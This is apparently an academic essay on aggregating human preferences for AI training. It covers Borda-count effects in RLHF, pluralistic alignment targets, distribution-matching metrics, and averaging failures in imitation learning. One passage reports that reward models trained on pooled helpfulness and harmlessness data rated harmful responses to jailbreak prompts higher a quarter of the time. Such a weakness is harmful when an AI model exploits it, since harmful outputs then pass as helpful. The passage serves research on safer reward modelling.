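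Maura-Rivero and colleagues checked this by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on 2,048 simulated comparisons from such a population. The model chose red almost every time. When they left green out, it chose blue, although the population's preferences between red and blue had not changed.

Green matters so much because all five people rank it directly below red. If green were replaced with "scarlet", a slightly worse version of red, the rankings would be the same. Red wins partly because the options include a near-copy of it. This is a practical problem for language models, which can phrase one answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many similar answers around them, though someone must still decide how close two answers have to be to count as similar.

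The rule also gives raters who understand it an incentive to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If the three blue supporters falsely claimed to prefer green to red, the totals would be 6 for blue, 5 for green and 4 for red, and blue would win.

Preference training doesn't always overrule majorities. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the top-scoring answer beats every other answer in a direct vote. Halpern and colleagues add that developers often take a majority vote on each pair before training. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many direct votes they win. Blue wins two, red one and green none, so blue comes first.

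*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also reports an earlier finding that training follows majority preferences if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Maura-Rivero and colleagues drew one simulated rater for each comparison, and red still won. But there were only three pairs, so each received hundreds of labels. The finding may apply only when the same pair rarely comes up twice, which is closer to how developers collect real data.

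Real reward models also depart from the theory because their scores aren't independent. The features that raise one answer's score also raise the scores of similar answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second, which no reasonable voting rule does.

### Noise or disagreement?

Going by the count can also hurt people who care a great deal about something. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. That saves the majority a small inconvenience but may deprive poorer students of information they need to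 afford college.

Here the majority wins, unlike in the vote on colours, but the outcome is arguably worse. A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. An even split between two answers could mean that nobody cares or that both halves care intensely. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also note that a method that gave full weight to strong preferences could let a few people with extreme preferences decide.

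Preference training ranks answers by average benefit if the differences between raters behave like random noise, with the same pattern for every answer. Pooling improved the chess models under roughly the same condition. The condition is plausible when raters check a sum and some misread it, but not when rich and poor students want different things.

Pooling can hide differences between instructions as well as differences between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They tested reward models on pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful response higher 3.7% of the time. The model trained on both halves did so 25.1% of the time, because a harmful response can earn a high score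 for being helpful.

Their alternative, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of scores for each response. Developers can then favour responses whose low-end scores are still acceptable, which in effect rejects those that some raters would strongly dislike. The best version reduced the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

### Does one assistant need one answer?

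A defender of pooling can reply that a company with one assistant has to choose one way for it to behave. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) describes preference training as using many people's preferences to determine a single global behaviour. If people disagree, any choice will disappoint some of them, but leaving the choice to one person would disappoint more.

On this view, the Borda count is a fairly sensible way to choose. All five people ranked red first or second, while two of them ranked blue last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the rule gives high scores to broadly acceptable answers, even if another answer has more enthusiastic supporters.

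Of the hundred givers from the beginning, 40 gave nothing, 15 gave 20 dollars and 45 gave 50. If each person now rates gifts made by an assistant and prefers amounts closer to their own, a gift of 20 dollars gets a Borda total of 115 out of a possible 200, giving nothing gets 95 and a gift of 50 gets 90. So the least common gift ranks first and the most common ranks last. The 20-dollar gift also wins both direct votes, by 60 to 40 against nothing and by 55 to 45 against 50 dollars. It is nobody's last choice, and unlike the mean gift of 25.50, it is an amount that some people gave.

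The usual criticism is that this produces bland answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count smooths over sharp disagreement and may reject an option that a majority strongly wants in favour of everyone's second choice. A mild compromise may be right for a shared gift, but it makes less sense for a poem, where half the readers might love a version the other half hate.

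The defence also assumes that the assistant has to treat everyone alike. A chatbot that asked students about their finances could mention the Pell Grant only to those who might need it. Much of the raters' disagreement would then disappear, because they were partly answering different questions. A single answer is most needed when the same decision applies to everyone or when the question is factual.

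Sometimes the votes don't favour any answer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example in which Ana prefers red to blue to green, Bob prefers green to red to blue, and Carla prefers blue to green to red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. The Borda totals are equal. Standard preference training still chose the same colour every time, which happened to be green. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) objects that a system which always gives the same answer can't express this lack of consensus.

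Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose a maximal lottery instead, a set of probabilities that no other set beats in a vote on average. In this case, their model gave each colour about a third of the time. But the lottery doesn't always reproduce the spread of opinion. In the vote among five people, it gives blue every time, although two of them prefer red. Even among Ana, Bob and Carla, someone who asks once gets only one colour, and whichever it is, two of the three prefer the same alternative.

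## The case for imitating the full spread of responses

Unlike a maximal lottery, a system that imitated the spread of first choices among the five voters would pick blue 60% of the time and red 40%. It would be designed to reproduce the voters' answers, not to find the best colour for the group.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, use the term "distributional pluralism" for imitating the full spread of responses. A model has this property, with respect to a chosen population, if it is as likely to give each response to a prompt as that population is. Distributional pluralism is one of three ways they describe for a model to represent people who disagree.

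A model has steerable pluralism if, given a question and any attribute from a set list, it answers in a way that is faithful to that attribute. The attributes might be cultures, schools of philosophy or particular values. The definition also fits a single person, so a model that answered as Ruth when told to would be steerable to Ruth. If the attribute is a group, its members may still disagree, and the developer again has to choose between their average, their most common answer and their spread.

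An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, a political term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, compare three kinds of model using the example of a city deciding whether to expand its car-free streets. In their made-up example, 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want to keep things as they are. A distributional model gives one of these answers in each reply, and over many replies the answers appear in those proportions. A model steered to prioritize access for people with limited mobility argues from that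 priority. An Overton model sets out all three positions in one reply.

The Overton reply doesn't imitate any respondent, because each resident who answers the survey picks one position. It also leaves out how many people hold each view, unless someone adds the figures. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that Overton and distributional pluralism may conflict, so one model may not be able to achieve both.

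### Why keep the disagreement?

Pooling responses removes scattered mistakes, but people can disagree without either side being mistaken, as a driver and a cyclist might about car-free streets. Sorensen and colleagues object that preference training treats such variation as noise. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, add that developers who filter out examples on which raters disagree remove the cases where values conflict and teach models to imitate a consensus that doesn't exist. They warn that a model fitted to the average preference may not be aligned with anyone in particular.

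If a system always gives the most common answer, minority views disappear from its answers. If 51% of residents want more car-free streets and 49% don't, the system supports more of them every time. This matters more when many institutions use the same system. If every bank copied the most common decision among loan officers, every bank could reject an applicant whom 49% of loan officers would have accepted.

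Simulations and forecasts also need the spread. Researchers use language models to test survey questions before asking people, and to simulate groups of people interacting. Suppose a charity wants to predict what the hundred givers would give. An imitator of their most common gift predicts a total of 5,000 dollars, almost twice the real 2,550. An imitator of the mean gets the total right but predicts that all hundred would give at least 20 dollars, when only 60 would. The charity needs to know how the gifts vary to get both answers right.

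Anyone who knows the full distribution can also work out the other two population targets, the mean gift and the most common one, but nobody can recover the distribution from either. However, the distribution doesn't show what Ruth gave, because it doesn't record who gave what.

### How to score a match

Total variation distance is a simple measure of how much an imitator's responses differ from its population's. For each possible response, we take the difference between how often the imitator gives it and how often the population does, ignoring the sign. We then add up the differences and halve the total. The result is the smallest fraction of responses that would have to change for the two distributions to match, so 0 means they are identical and 1 means they don't overlap.

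An imitator that always gives 50 dollars is off by 0.40 on the probability of giving nothing, 0.15 on the probability of giving 20 dollars and 0.55 on the probability of giving 50. Half the sum of these errors is 0.55. The table compares this imitator with some other imitators of the hundred givers.

| Imitator | Gives 0 | Gives 20 | Gives 50 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full spread | 40% | 15% | 45% | 0 |
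| Never gives 20 | 47.5% | 0% | 52.5% | 0.15 |
| One third each | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.18 |
| Ruth | 20% | 0% | 80% | 0.35 |
| Most common gift | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.55 |
| Mean gift (25.50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

The second row shows a weakness of the score, because an imitator that leaves out the 15 people who gave 20 dollars does better than one that includes them but gives 20 too often. Wu and Bodhwani make the same point with a model that is at a distance of only 0.1 from its population but never gives an answer that one person in ten chose. They recommend reporting what happens to rare answers alongside any overall distance.

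Total variation also ignores how far apart the responses are. If a person gives $50, an imitator that gives $49 is scored as just as wrong as one that gives nothing. Other measures, such as the Wasserstein distance, account for the size of the gap, but they require a way to measure the distance between two answers, which is easy for dollars and hard for opinions.

Many studies use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint. Unlike KL divergence, it is always finite. For the imitator that always gives 50, it is 0.35 bits. Some researchers report its square root, here 0.59, so readers have to check which figure a study uses.

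The human data are uncertain too. If the hundred givers were a random sample from a large population, a second sample of a hundred would typically be about 0.08 away from the first. If two models score 0.05 and 0.07 against one such sample, the difference between them may be due to chance.

Researchers also have to choose how to measure a model's distribution. They can look at the probabilities it assigns to each option, draw many answers, or ask it to state percentages, and the results may disagree. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes training a model to draw answers in the proportions given. On test prompts from two tasks, this training reduced the error to 0.04 and 0.03, while the best temperature setting without training left it at 0.25.

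### Disagreement or ignorance?

Suppose a model is asked for people's favourite colour and assigns 60% to blue and 40% to red. This may be right for a group that splits 60 to 40. But the model might assign the same probabilities for a group whose members all share one favourite, if it has too little information to predict which. If that favourite is blue, 40% of the model's sampled answers will be red, an answer nobody in the group would give.

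An ordinary calibration check won't detect this, because over many questions of the second type, the favoured answer is right 60% of the time, just as the model predicted. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, compare it to predicting a 50% chance of heads, which is equally well calibrated whether the coin is fair or comes from a mixed batch of coins with opposite biases that the model can't tell apart.

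Their solution is to collect answers from two people, chosen independently, for each question. During training, the model predicts the first answer, then predicts the second after seeing the first. If the model already has the right distribution, seeing one person's answer shouldn't change its prediction for another, so a change means it was missing something.

In the group known to split 60 to 40, the probability that a second person says blue stays at 60% after the first says blue. In the unanimous group, it rises to 100%. A model that assigns equal probability to 80% or 40% of the group liking blue falls between these cases. It also starts at 60%, but one answer of blue makes the 80% share twice as likely as the 40% share, so its prediction rises to 66.7%.

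Johnson and colleagues use this change to measure error. If p is the original probability of an answer and q is its probability after one person has given it, the variance of the true share around the model's estimate is p(q − p). In the three cases this is 0, 0.24 and 0.04. The square roots, 0, 0.49 and 0.2, estimate how far the true share typically is from 60%. In the intermediate case the true share is either 80% or 40%, which is exactly 20 percentage points away.

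After training, the system can make this check without asking anyone, by feeding the model's own answer back as if a person had given it. The calculation is valid if the model is well calibrated at predicting pairs of answers, which isn't guaranteed. It also requires training data with at least two answers per question, and many records of human behaviour have only one, like most of the middle-game chess positions. The two answers must also come from different people. If Ruth gave both, her habits would make them similar, even if the model had the population's shares exactly right. A later section covers how the method performed on ambiguous images.

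The distinction between disagreement within a group and a model's uncertainty about the group affects what a system should do next. When the group really splits 60 to 40, the system learns almost nothing new about the group by asking one more person. When the group is unanimous but the model can't tell which colour the group likes, one person's answer is enough to find out. Bao and colleagues similarly separate disagreement over values from missing information. When values differ, a system may need to present several positions or adapt to the context. When information is missing, it should ask for clarification or decline to answer.

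### Does each user get a random opinion?

A resident who asks a distributional model about car-free streets gets one position, and her neighbour may get the opposite one. The same could happen if each asked a random passer-by, but people don't usually consult an assistant for that kind of answer. Sorensen and colleagues agree that randomness is unwelcome where a company needs tight control over the model's behaviour, such as in customer support.

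The best reply is that a system can learn the distribution without sampling its answers from it. It could tell the resident that about half of people want a broad expansion, or set out the three positions as an Overton model would. Sampling makes more sense when someone will look at many outputs together, as in a simulated survey. If a conversation with a simulated resident lasts more than one turn, the system can keep the opinions consistent by sampling them once and reusing them.

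This reply concedes something. For one person who wants one answer, the full spread is useful as information and often unsuitable as behaviour.

### Copying mistakes and malice

A model that exactly matches the spread of human responses also reproduces people's errors. This is a clear disadvantage on factual questions, because answers sampled from a mixture of people can't be more accurate than the best contributor's unless people write more about what they know. Sorensen and colleagues treat such questions separately, counting an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds would agree with it. There is little reason to preserve the spread of wrong answers unless the aim is to study mistakes.

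Harmful answers are harder to handle because some are common. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a distributional model will often give common opinions, even harmful ones, and suggest limiting it to a window of reasonable answers. The later section on safety covers the separate problem of the rare people who would do something catastrophic.

Any such filter changes the target. If a developer removed the forty people who gave nothing, judging that unreasonable, 25% of the remaining people would have given 20 dollars and 75% would have given 50. This distribution is 0.4 away from that of the real population. The filtered system might behave better, but it would badly mislead a charity that used it to predict donations. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask developers to state whether they are estimating what people believe or deliberately changing it.

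The same problem affects copies of a single decision-maker. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, estimated how much each fact about an applicant weighed in a set of historical German credit decisions. The combination of marital status and sex had a relative weight of 0.16, and being a foreign worker 0.13, compared with 0.17 for length of employment. The language models they tested relied less on both attributes than the original decisions did, so matching those decisions more closely would have meant more discrimination.

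### Who is in the population?

The spread of responses depends on the population it is drawn from. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another support a policy. If the groups are the same size, overall support is 50%. If the first group makes up 90% of the population, overall support is 74%. A developer's choice of population can therefore change the target by 24 points, even if everyone's opinions stay the same.

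A general assistant has no obvious group to imitate. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population of ChatGPT would be but offer no answer. In practice, whoever supplies the data may make the choice. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that paid annotators' judgements are treated as "human preferences", though managers or clients often decide which values the annotators should favour.

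A model can match the whole population without matching any group within it. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, support is 80% in one group and 20% in a second group of equal size, but a model predicts 20% for the first and 80% for the second. Its prediction of 50% support overall is correct, although its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

Checking smaller groups helps only if each group has enough people. A survey of 1,000 people divided by five age bands, two genders and five religions has 50 groups averaging 20 people each. If 40% of such a group holds a view, the survey's estimate will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. A model trained to match these estimates closely would be learning the survey's random sampling errors.

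On many open questions, no one has surveyed the population. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) proposes a method that needs no opinion data for training. A language model writes perspectives for people with different demographic profiles, and the system combines the resulting predictions. Across four models, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the system's predictions and survey results was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than that of Modular Pluralism, an earlier system that uses several models specialised for different communities.

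That is useful where there is no survey, but an invented person, however believable, is not a real respondent. Someone also has to decide how much weight each simulated group gets. With equal weights, splitting one group into two doubles its influence, much as adding a near-copy of red helped red win the vote on colours.

Defenders of the full spread can fairly reply that every target has this problem, since somebody also has to pick Ruth, or the raters whose votes shape an assistant. An explicit reference population at least lets outsiders check how well the model matches it and object to the choice of population.

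### Training for coverage or for the spread

In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues knew of no post-training method designed to bring a model's answers closer to the distribution of answers in a population. Developers now have methods for this and for Overton answers, and the two types of method reward quite different things.

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to list many perspectives and then summarise them. They rewarded each reply for covering a larger share of a set of reference perspectives, avoiding repetition and using the right format. They matched each perspective in a reply to at most one reference, so a vague statement couldn't count as several. On a test of how well replies expressed the reference perspectives, one model with 3 billion parameters averaged 46.7 after training, up from 27.2 when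 the researchers had only asked it for multiple viewpoints.

The reward doesn't depend on how many people hold each view, so a perspective that 2% of people share gets the same reward as one that 60% share. A view that nobody holds isn't penalized as long as it differs from the others in the reply. Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring validity, the share of a model's perspectives that people actually support, as well as coverage. A language model generated the references before people reviewed them, and Fu and colleagues used another model to ensure that every situation had at least five. The training therefore rewards breadth, but it isn't direct evidence that the model covers what a real population thinks.

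A model can cover more views without sounding more moderate. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a finding that models with higher Overton coverage tend to score somewhat lower on political neutrality. Developers therefore need to train a model differently depending on whether they want one centrist answer or every reasonable answer.

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate the full spread of responses. They collected more than 90 tasks in which answers vary, including surveys, individual people's judgements and random numbers. Each training example begins with a description of the source, followed by several of its answers in random order. The model learns to predict only the answers, not the description or the questions.

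When the model predicts the first answer, it has only the description to go on, so it scores best by giving each possible answer the probability it has in the source. By the tenth, it has nine earlier answers as evidence and scores best by adjusting to them. If they all came from Ruth, its predictions should shift towards how Ruth answers. The same training therefore teaches both distributional and steerable pluralism, and users can choose whether the model imitates a population or a person by changing the prompt.

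In 21 comparisons on data from sources not used in training, the tuned models matched the target distributions better than their base models in 10, equally well in 10 and worse in one. The tuning also increased variety. In 100 answers to each of several tasks with many valid solutions, the tuned version of Gemma, a Google model, gave an average of 40.5 different valid answers, compared with 6.2 for the standard instruction-tuned version.

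Developers no longer have to choose before training between imitating one person and imitating the full spread, at least for models of this size (8 to 14 billion parameters). They still have to choose between the spread and a single best answer, since the tuned models generally did worse than instruction-tuned ones on standard tests with one correct answer. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues suspect that these two aims may be so fundamentally opposed that developers will need separate models, which they could combine or choose between for each task.

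## When averaging produces behaviour that no human shows

An imitator that averages the responses of a whole population can behave in a way that no one in that population does. The mean gift of 25.50 dollars was an example that does little harm, but averaging how people drive can cause a crash.

### The mean of two clusters

Suppose half the drivers on a road pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, with the middle of the car 2 metres from the middle of the obstacle. A car hits the obstacle if that distance is less than 1.5 metres. An imitator learns to choose one position, and its penalty is the squared distance between that position and each driver's. If it passes on the left, its penalty is 0 for half the drivers and 16 (4 metres squared) for the other half, an average of 8. If it steers straight at the obstacle, it is 2 metres from every driver's position, so its average penalty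 is 4.

Training therefore leads the imitator to crash. For a position g metres to the right of the obstacle's centre, the average penalty is ½(g + 2)² + ½(g − 2)², which simplifies to g² + 4 and is lowest when g is 0. An uneven split moves the lowest-penalty position, but seldom far enough to avoid the obstacle. If 70% of drivers pass on the left, the mean is 0.8 metres to the left, which still leads to a collision. The imitator passes safely only if more than seven in eight drivers choose the same side.

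In *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (2023), Pearce, Rashid and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated claw machine, where an imitator picks a point on an image and wins if the point is on a toy. With two toys, an imitator trained with squared error can pick the gap between them. Predicting a bell curve of positions instead of a single position doesn't solve this, because the curve still peaks at the mean. In the road example, the best-fitting bell curve would send about 55% of cars into the obstacle.

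A diffusion model can keep the two clusters apart. It refines random numbers in steps until they form an action, and different starting numbers can lead to different clusters. Pearce and colleagues compared diffusion models with squared-error models on 566 recordings of people controlling a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. Each person did four tasks, such as opening a microwave, and the recordings contained 25 different sequences of tasks. The humans completed four tasks 98% of the time, the best diffusion models 88% to 89%, and the best squared-error model 69%. In the video game Counter-Strike, a skilled player scored 36.5, a diffusion model 24.0, and a squared-error model 17.8. The game recordings came from one person, who also had to make choices, such as which enemy to aim at.

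Averaging may explain only part of these gaps. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared squared-error training with flow models, close relatives of diffusion models, on 28 robot benchmarks. With the same networks, the flow models did more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks. They also replaced one set of human demonstrations with those of a program that always did the same thing in the same situation. This left no clusters to average across, yet the flow models' lead shrank only from 20 percentage points to 8. Pan and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to refining actions in steps, with added noise during training.

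Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, ran a cleaner test using four simulated navigation tasks with between two and sixteen valid routes around obstacles. A system that learned to output a single path took the invalid average path in all four tasks and never succeeded. On a real surgical robot that could grasp tissue in two ways, averaging the two grasps also had a 0% success rate. Another system learned only one of the grasps and succeeded 85% of the time. That is good enough if the aim is to grasp tissue, but it would be a poor imitation of demonstrators who use both grasps.

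Methods that can represent several clusters of actions may still produce actions between them. In the navigation tasks, one flow model succeeded at least 99% of the time with two or four routes, but only 47% and 41% of the time in the two tasks with sixteen. Such a model turns random numbers into paths smoothly, so as the numbers move from values that give one route to values that give another, the path changes gradually and can pass through the obstacle between the routes. A sharper transition makes these invalid paths rarer.

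*Physical AI* recommends judging such systems by how well and how consistently they carry out each strategy, rather than by their average error. The car that hits the obstacle would have a lower average error than one that always passes safely on the left.

Language models mostly avoid this problem because they generate text one word at a time, and no word is halfway between "left" and "right". But over many words, they can still produce a sequence that no human would write, even if each word is one a human might have chosen.

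### A new person at every step

Suppose the same drivers meet ten obstacles, and each driver always passes on the same side. An imitator that makes a stepwise draw picks a new driver to copy at every obstacle, so it can produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally likely sequences of lefts and rights. Only two of these, all left and all right, match any driver, and the other 99.8% match none. Even with two obstacles, half of the possible sequences match no driver. The imitator would still match the population perfectly on a test that checked one obstacle at a time.

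Robots can make this mistake within a single movement. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that must push a T-shaped block and can go round either side of it. If the robot samples each small step separately, it may alternate between the two routes and jitter. Diffusion Policy generates a whole sequence of steps at once, so the robot commits to one side. For most tasks, the robot did best when it carried out eight steps before planning again, because longer sequences made it slow to react.

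Chi and colleagues also tested this on the kitchen tasks. Two versions of Diffusion Policy dealt with at least four objects in 96% and 99% of runs, compared with 44% for an earlier system that samples each movement separately. The systems differed in other ways, so separate sampling may not account for the whole difference. A system that generates whole sequences can still average them if it is trained with squared error, because the mean of a left-hand route and a right-hand route still leads into the block.

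Psychologists have met the same problem in learning curves. William Estes warned in *The Problem of Inference from Curves Based on Group Data* (1956) that a group's average curve needn't have the shape of any individual's curve. In *The Learning Curve* (2004), Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam examined conditioning and maze experiments with pigeons, rats, rabbits and mice. The group averages rose smoothly, but individual animals often improved abruptly.

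If twenty learners each switch from always wrong to always right on a different one of twenty trials, the group's accuracy rises by 5 percentage points per trial. An imitator that copied a randomly chosen learner on each trial would reproduce this curve exactly. But it would get trial 10 right and trial 11 wrong 22.5% of the time, although no learner ever gets a trial wrong after getting one right.

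### How a full history fixes the draw

As with the repeated gifts, an imitator that predicts perfectly from its whole history makes a fixed draw, so once it has passed one obstacle on the left, it passes later ones on the left too.

The same holds when drivers are less consistent. Suppose half the drivers go left 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. After one left, the imitator is 90% likely to be copying a driver who usually goes left, so the probability of another left is 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). After two lefts it is 89%, and it soon approaches 90%.

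Each of these probabilities is the share of human runs that begin with the longer history divided by the share that begin with the shorter one. Multiplying the probabilities along a sequence cancels everything except the share of human runs that follow the whole sequence. The imitator therefore produces every sequence exactly as often as a fixed draw would.

This depends on the imitator remembering its earlier choices, and remembering only the latest one may not be enough. With the looser habits, an imitator that remembers only its last choice repeats it 82% of the time, no matter how many times in a row it has gone left. Over 100 obstacles it typically goes left between 39 and 61 times, while each driver goes left either about 90 times or about 10.

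Changing the temperature also breaks the match. Suppose an imperfect imitator has started on the left and, at a temperature of 1, has a 1% chance of switching sides at each of the next nine obstacles. It switches at least once in about 9% of runs. Doubling the temperature raises the chance at each obstacle to about 9%, and the imitator then switches at least once in 58% of runs.

Lowering the temperature has a different effect. If 55% of drivers always go left around obstacles and 45% always go right, an imitator at a temperature near zero goes left at every obstacle. Some real drivers do the same, but the imitator never reproduces the behaviour of the 45% who go right.

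### The most common choice every time

When people's habits are less consistent, always making the most common choice also produces sequences that no person would produce. Ruth gives 50 dollars on 80% of days. If her gifts are independent, the probability that she gives 50 dollars on 100 days in a row is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about one in 5 billion. An imitator that always gives her most common amount gives 50 dollars every day.

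Ruth's most probable single sequence is 100 gifts of 50 dollars. Any particular sequence with 20 days of nothing is about a trillion times less likely, but there are about 5 × 10²⁰ such sequences, and their combined probability is about 10%. She almost always gives nothing on between 10 and 30 days, so the most probable record is quite unlike a typical one.

Taking the most common choice at every step may not lead to the most common overall behaviour. Suppose 40 out of 100 drivers stay on a motorway, and the other 60 leave at the first exit and split evenly between three smaller roads. An imitator that follows the majority leaves the motorway and then takes one of the smaller roads. 20 drivers use that route, half as many as stay on the motorway.

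Pearce and colleagues' kitchen experiment showed a related trade-off. One version of their diffusion model generated several possible actions and chose one from the densest cluster. This increased the share of runs with four completed tasks from 77% to 89%. By one measure, it also made the robot less like the people it had learned from, as the distance between their distributions of kitchen states rose from 0.34 to 0.42.

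### Majorities on separate questions

Majority answers can also be inconsistent with each other. In a standard example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. By law, the defendant is liable if there was a contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Was there a contract? | Did the defendant break its terms? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
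| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict the law that all three accept. This is called the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, Christian List and Philip Pettit (2002) proved that no procedure, including majority voting, can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers if it accepts any consistent individual views, counts everyone equally, and settles every question by the same rule, using only the answers to that question.

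A language model that had learned these judges' answers perfectly could avoid the dilemma within one conversation. At a temperature of 1, it would say there was a contract two thirds of the time. Only judges 1 and 2 gave that answer, so the model would then answer the second question "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and that would determine its answer to the third. Each judge's full set of answers would appear a third of the time.

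If a user asks the three questions in separate conversations, the model has no access to its other answers. At a temperature near zero, it always gives the majority answer to each question, and together those answers are contradictory. At a temperature of 1, 56% of its sets of answers match no judge's set.

Pearce and colleagues found a physical version of this problem in robot systems that predict the parts of a movement separately, such as the horizontal and vertical position of a claw. If toys are in the top left and bottom right corners, drawing the two positions separately sends the claw to an empty corner half the time. On the kitchen tasks, a model that predicted each of the nine joint movements separately completed four tasks in only 34% of runs, half the rate for squared error. Rounding may explain part of the gap, since this method allowed only 20 values per joint.

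A set of majority answers can be consistent even if almost nobody gives all of them. If 60% of people hold the majority view on each of ten unrelated questions, only 0.6% hold it on all ten. The same arithmetic applies to body measurements. In *The "Average Man"?* (1952), Gilbert Daniels compared more than 4,000 US Air Force flying personnel on ten measurements and found that none was close to average on all ten. If 30% of men were close to average on each measurement and the measurements were unrelated, only about 6 in a million would be close on all ten. Real measurements are related, since tall men tend to have long arms, but evidently too weakly for any of the men in Daniels's sample to be close to average on all ten.

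### Guesses that count as knowledge

To match a fixed draw, an imitator must learn from its own past actions, but doing so can mislead it. In *Shaking the foundations* (2021), Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues give an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told which box holds the prize and always opens that one. The imitator learns from records that include the expert's choices and the boxes' contents, but not what the expert was told.

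In half the records the expert opens box 1, and in the other half box 2, so the imitator picks a box at random. It then predicts a prize with certainty, because every box the expert opened contained one, although the true probability is 50%. The imitator is treating its own guess as evidence of where the prize is, as if the expert had made the choice. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion.

An imitator's delusions can persist even after it sees evidence against them. In a second example, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The imitator starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best, then tries machine 3 at random. If it treats this choice as the expert's, its estimate of the probability that machine 3 is best rises to 60%. If the machine then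 pays nothing, the estimate falls only to 33%. This is still higher than the original 20%, although the imitator has learned only that machine 3 failed to pay, which by itself would have lowered the estimate to 8%.

Each further loss on machine 3 doubles the odds that it is the best. In two of three 20-round runs, the imitator that counted its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine. When it learned only from the payouts, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

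The imitator of the ten-obstacle drivers, however, should not ignore its own choices, because it would go back to making a new draw at every obstacle. Its hidden fact is which driver to copy, and its first choice can settle that because nothing on the road depends on the answer. In the box example, the hidden fact is where the prize is, and choosing a box doesn't move it. Ortega and colleagues note that the confident prediction would be right if the choice came first and determined the contents of the boxes. An imitator therefore has to stay consistent with its own choices about whom to copy without treating them as evidence about the world. To distinguish the two cases, it needs to know what caused the demonstrators' actions, which may not be in the records of those actions.

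Cohen and colleagues rule out the slot-machine error by having their imitator update its estimate of the demonstrator's policy only on actions the demonstrator chose. But they assume that the imitator and demonstrator have seen the same history. If the demonstrator knew something the imitator didn't, choices based on that knowledge would look random to the imitator.

Language models can have the same problem. A person who writes that a café serves cheeseburgers has usually seen the menu. If a model generates that sentence as a guess, it may continue as though the writer had seen the menu. Ortega and colleagues imagine an ordering chatbot that keeps returning to cheeseburgers after the customer has corrected it, but they don't measure how often real models do this. They expect the problem to be small when the model's input already contains the relevant facts, such as the menu. They also warn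 that training a model on its own generated text would reinforce its delusions.

One remedy is to let the imitator act during training and then have an informed expert show what they would have done at that point. The penalty depends on how much probability the imitator gave to the expert's action. If the imitator opens a box, finds the frog and gets another try, the expert chooses the other box. The imitator learns to treat finding the frog, rather than its own first choice alone, as evidence about which box to open next.

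This requires an expert who is available throughout training, and even unlimited recordings can't replace one. If the recorded expert opened box 1 and the imitator opens box 2, the recording doesn't show what the expert would do next. A recording in which the expert opened box 2 doesn't help either, because in that recording the prize was in box 2. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered learning from recordings alone an open problem.

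### When averaging is harmless

When a choice is considered on its own, only the mean can produce a response that nobody gives. Averaging is still useful in that case if people are aiming at the same thing and their errors are independent, as with the estimates of a table's length.

When everyone's behaviour forms a single cluster, the mean lies inside it. On an empty road, drivers keep roughly to the middle of the lane, so their average position is a normal place to drive. Many robot benchmarks are like this. On three tasks, Pan and colleagues had a flow model use the mean of 64 possible actions instead of drawing one. Success rates fell slightly, from 97% to 95%, 99% to 97% and 80% to 76%.

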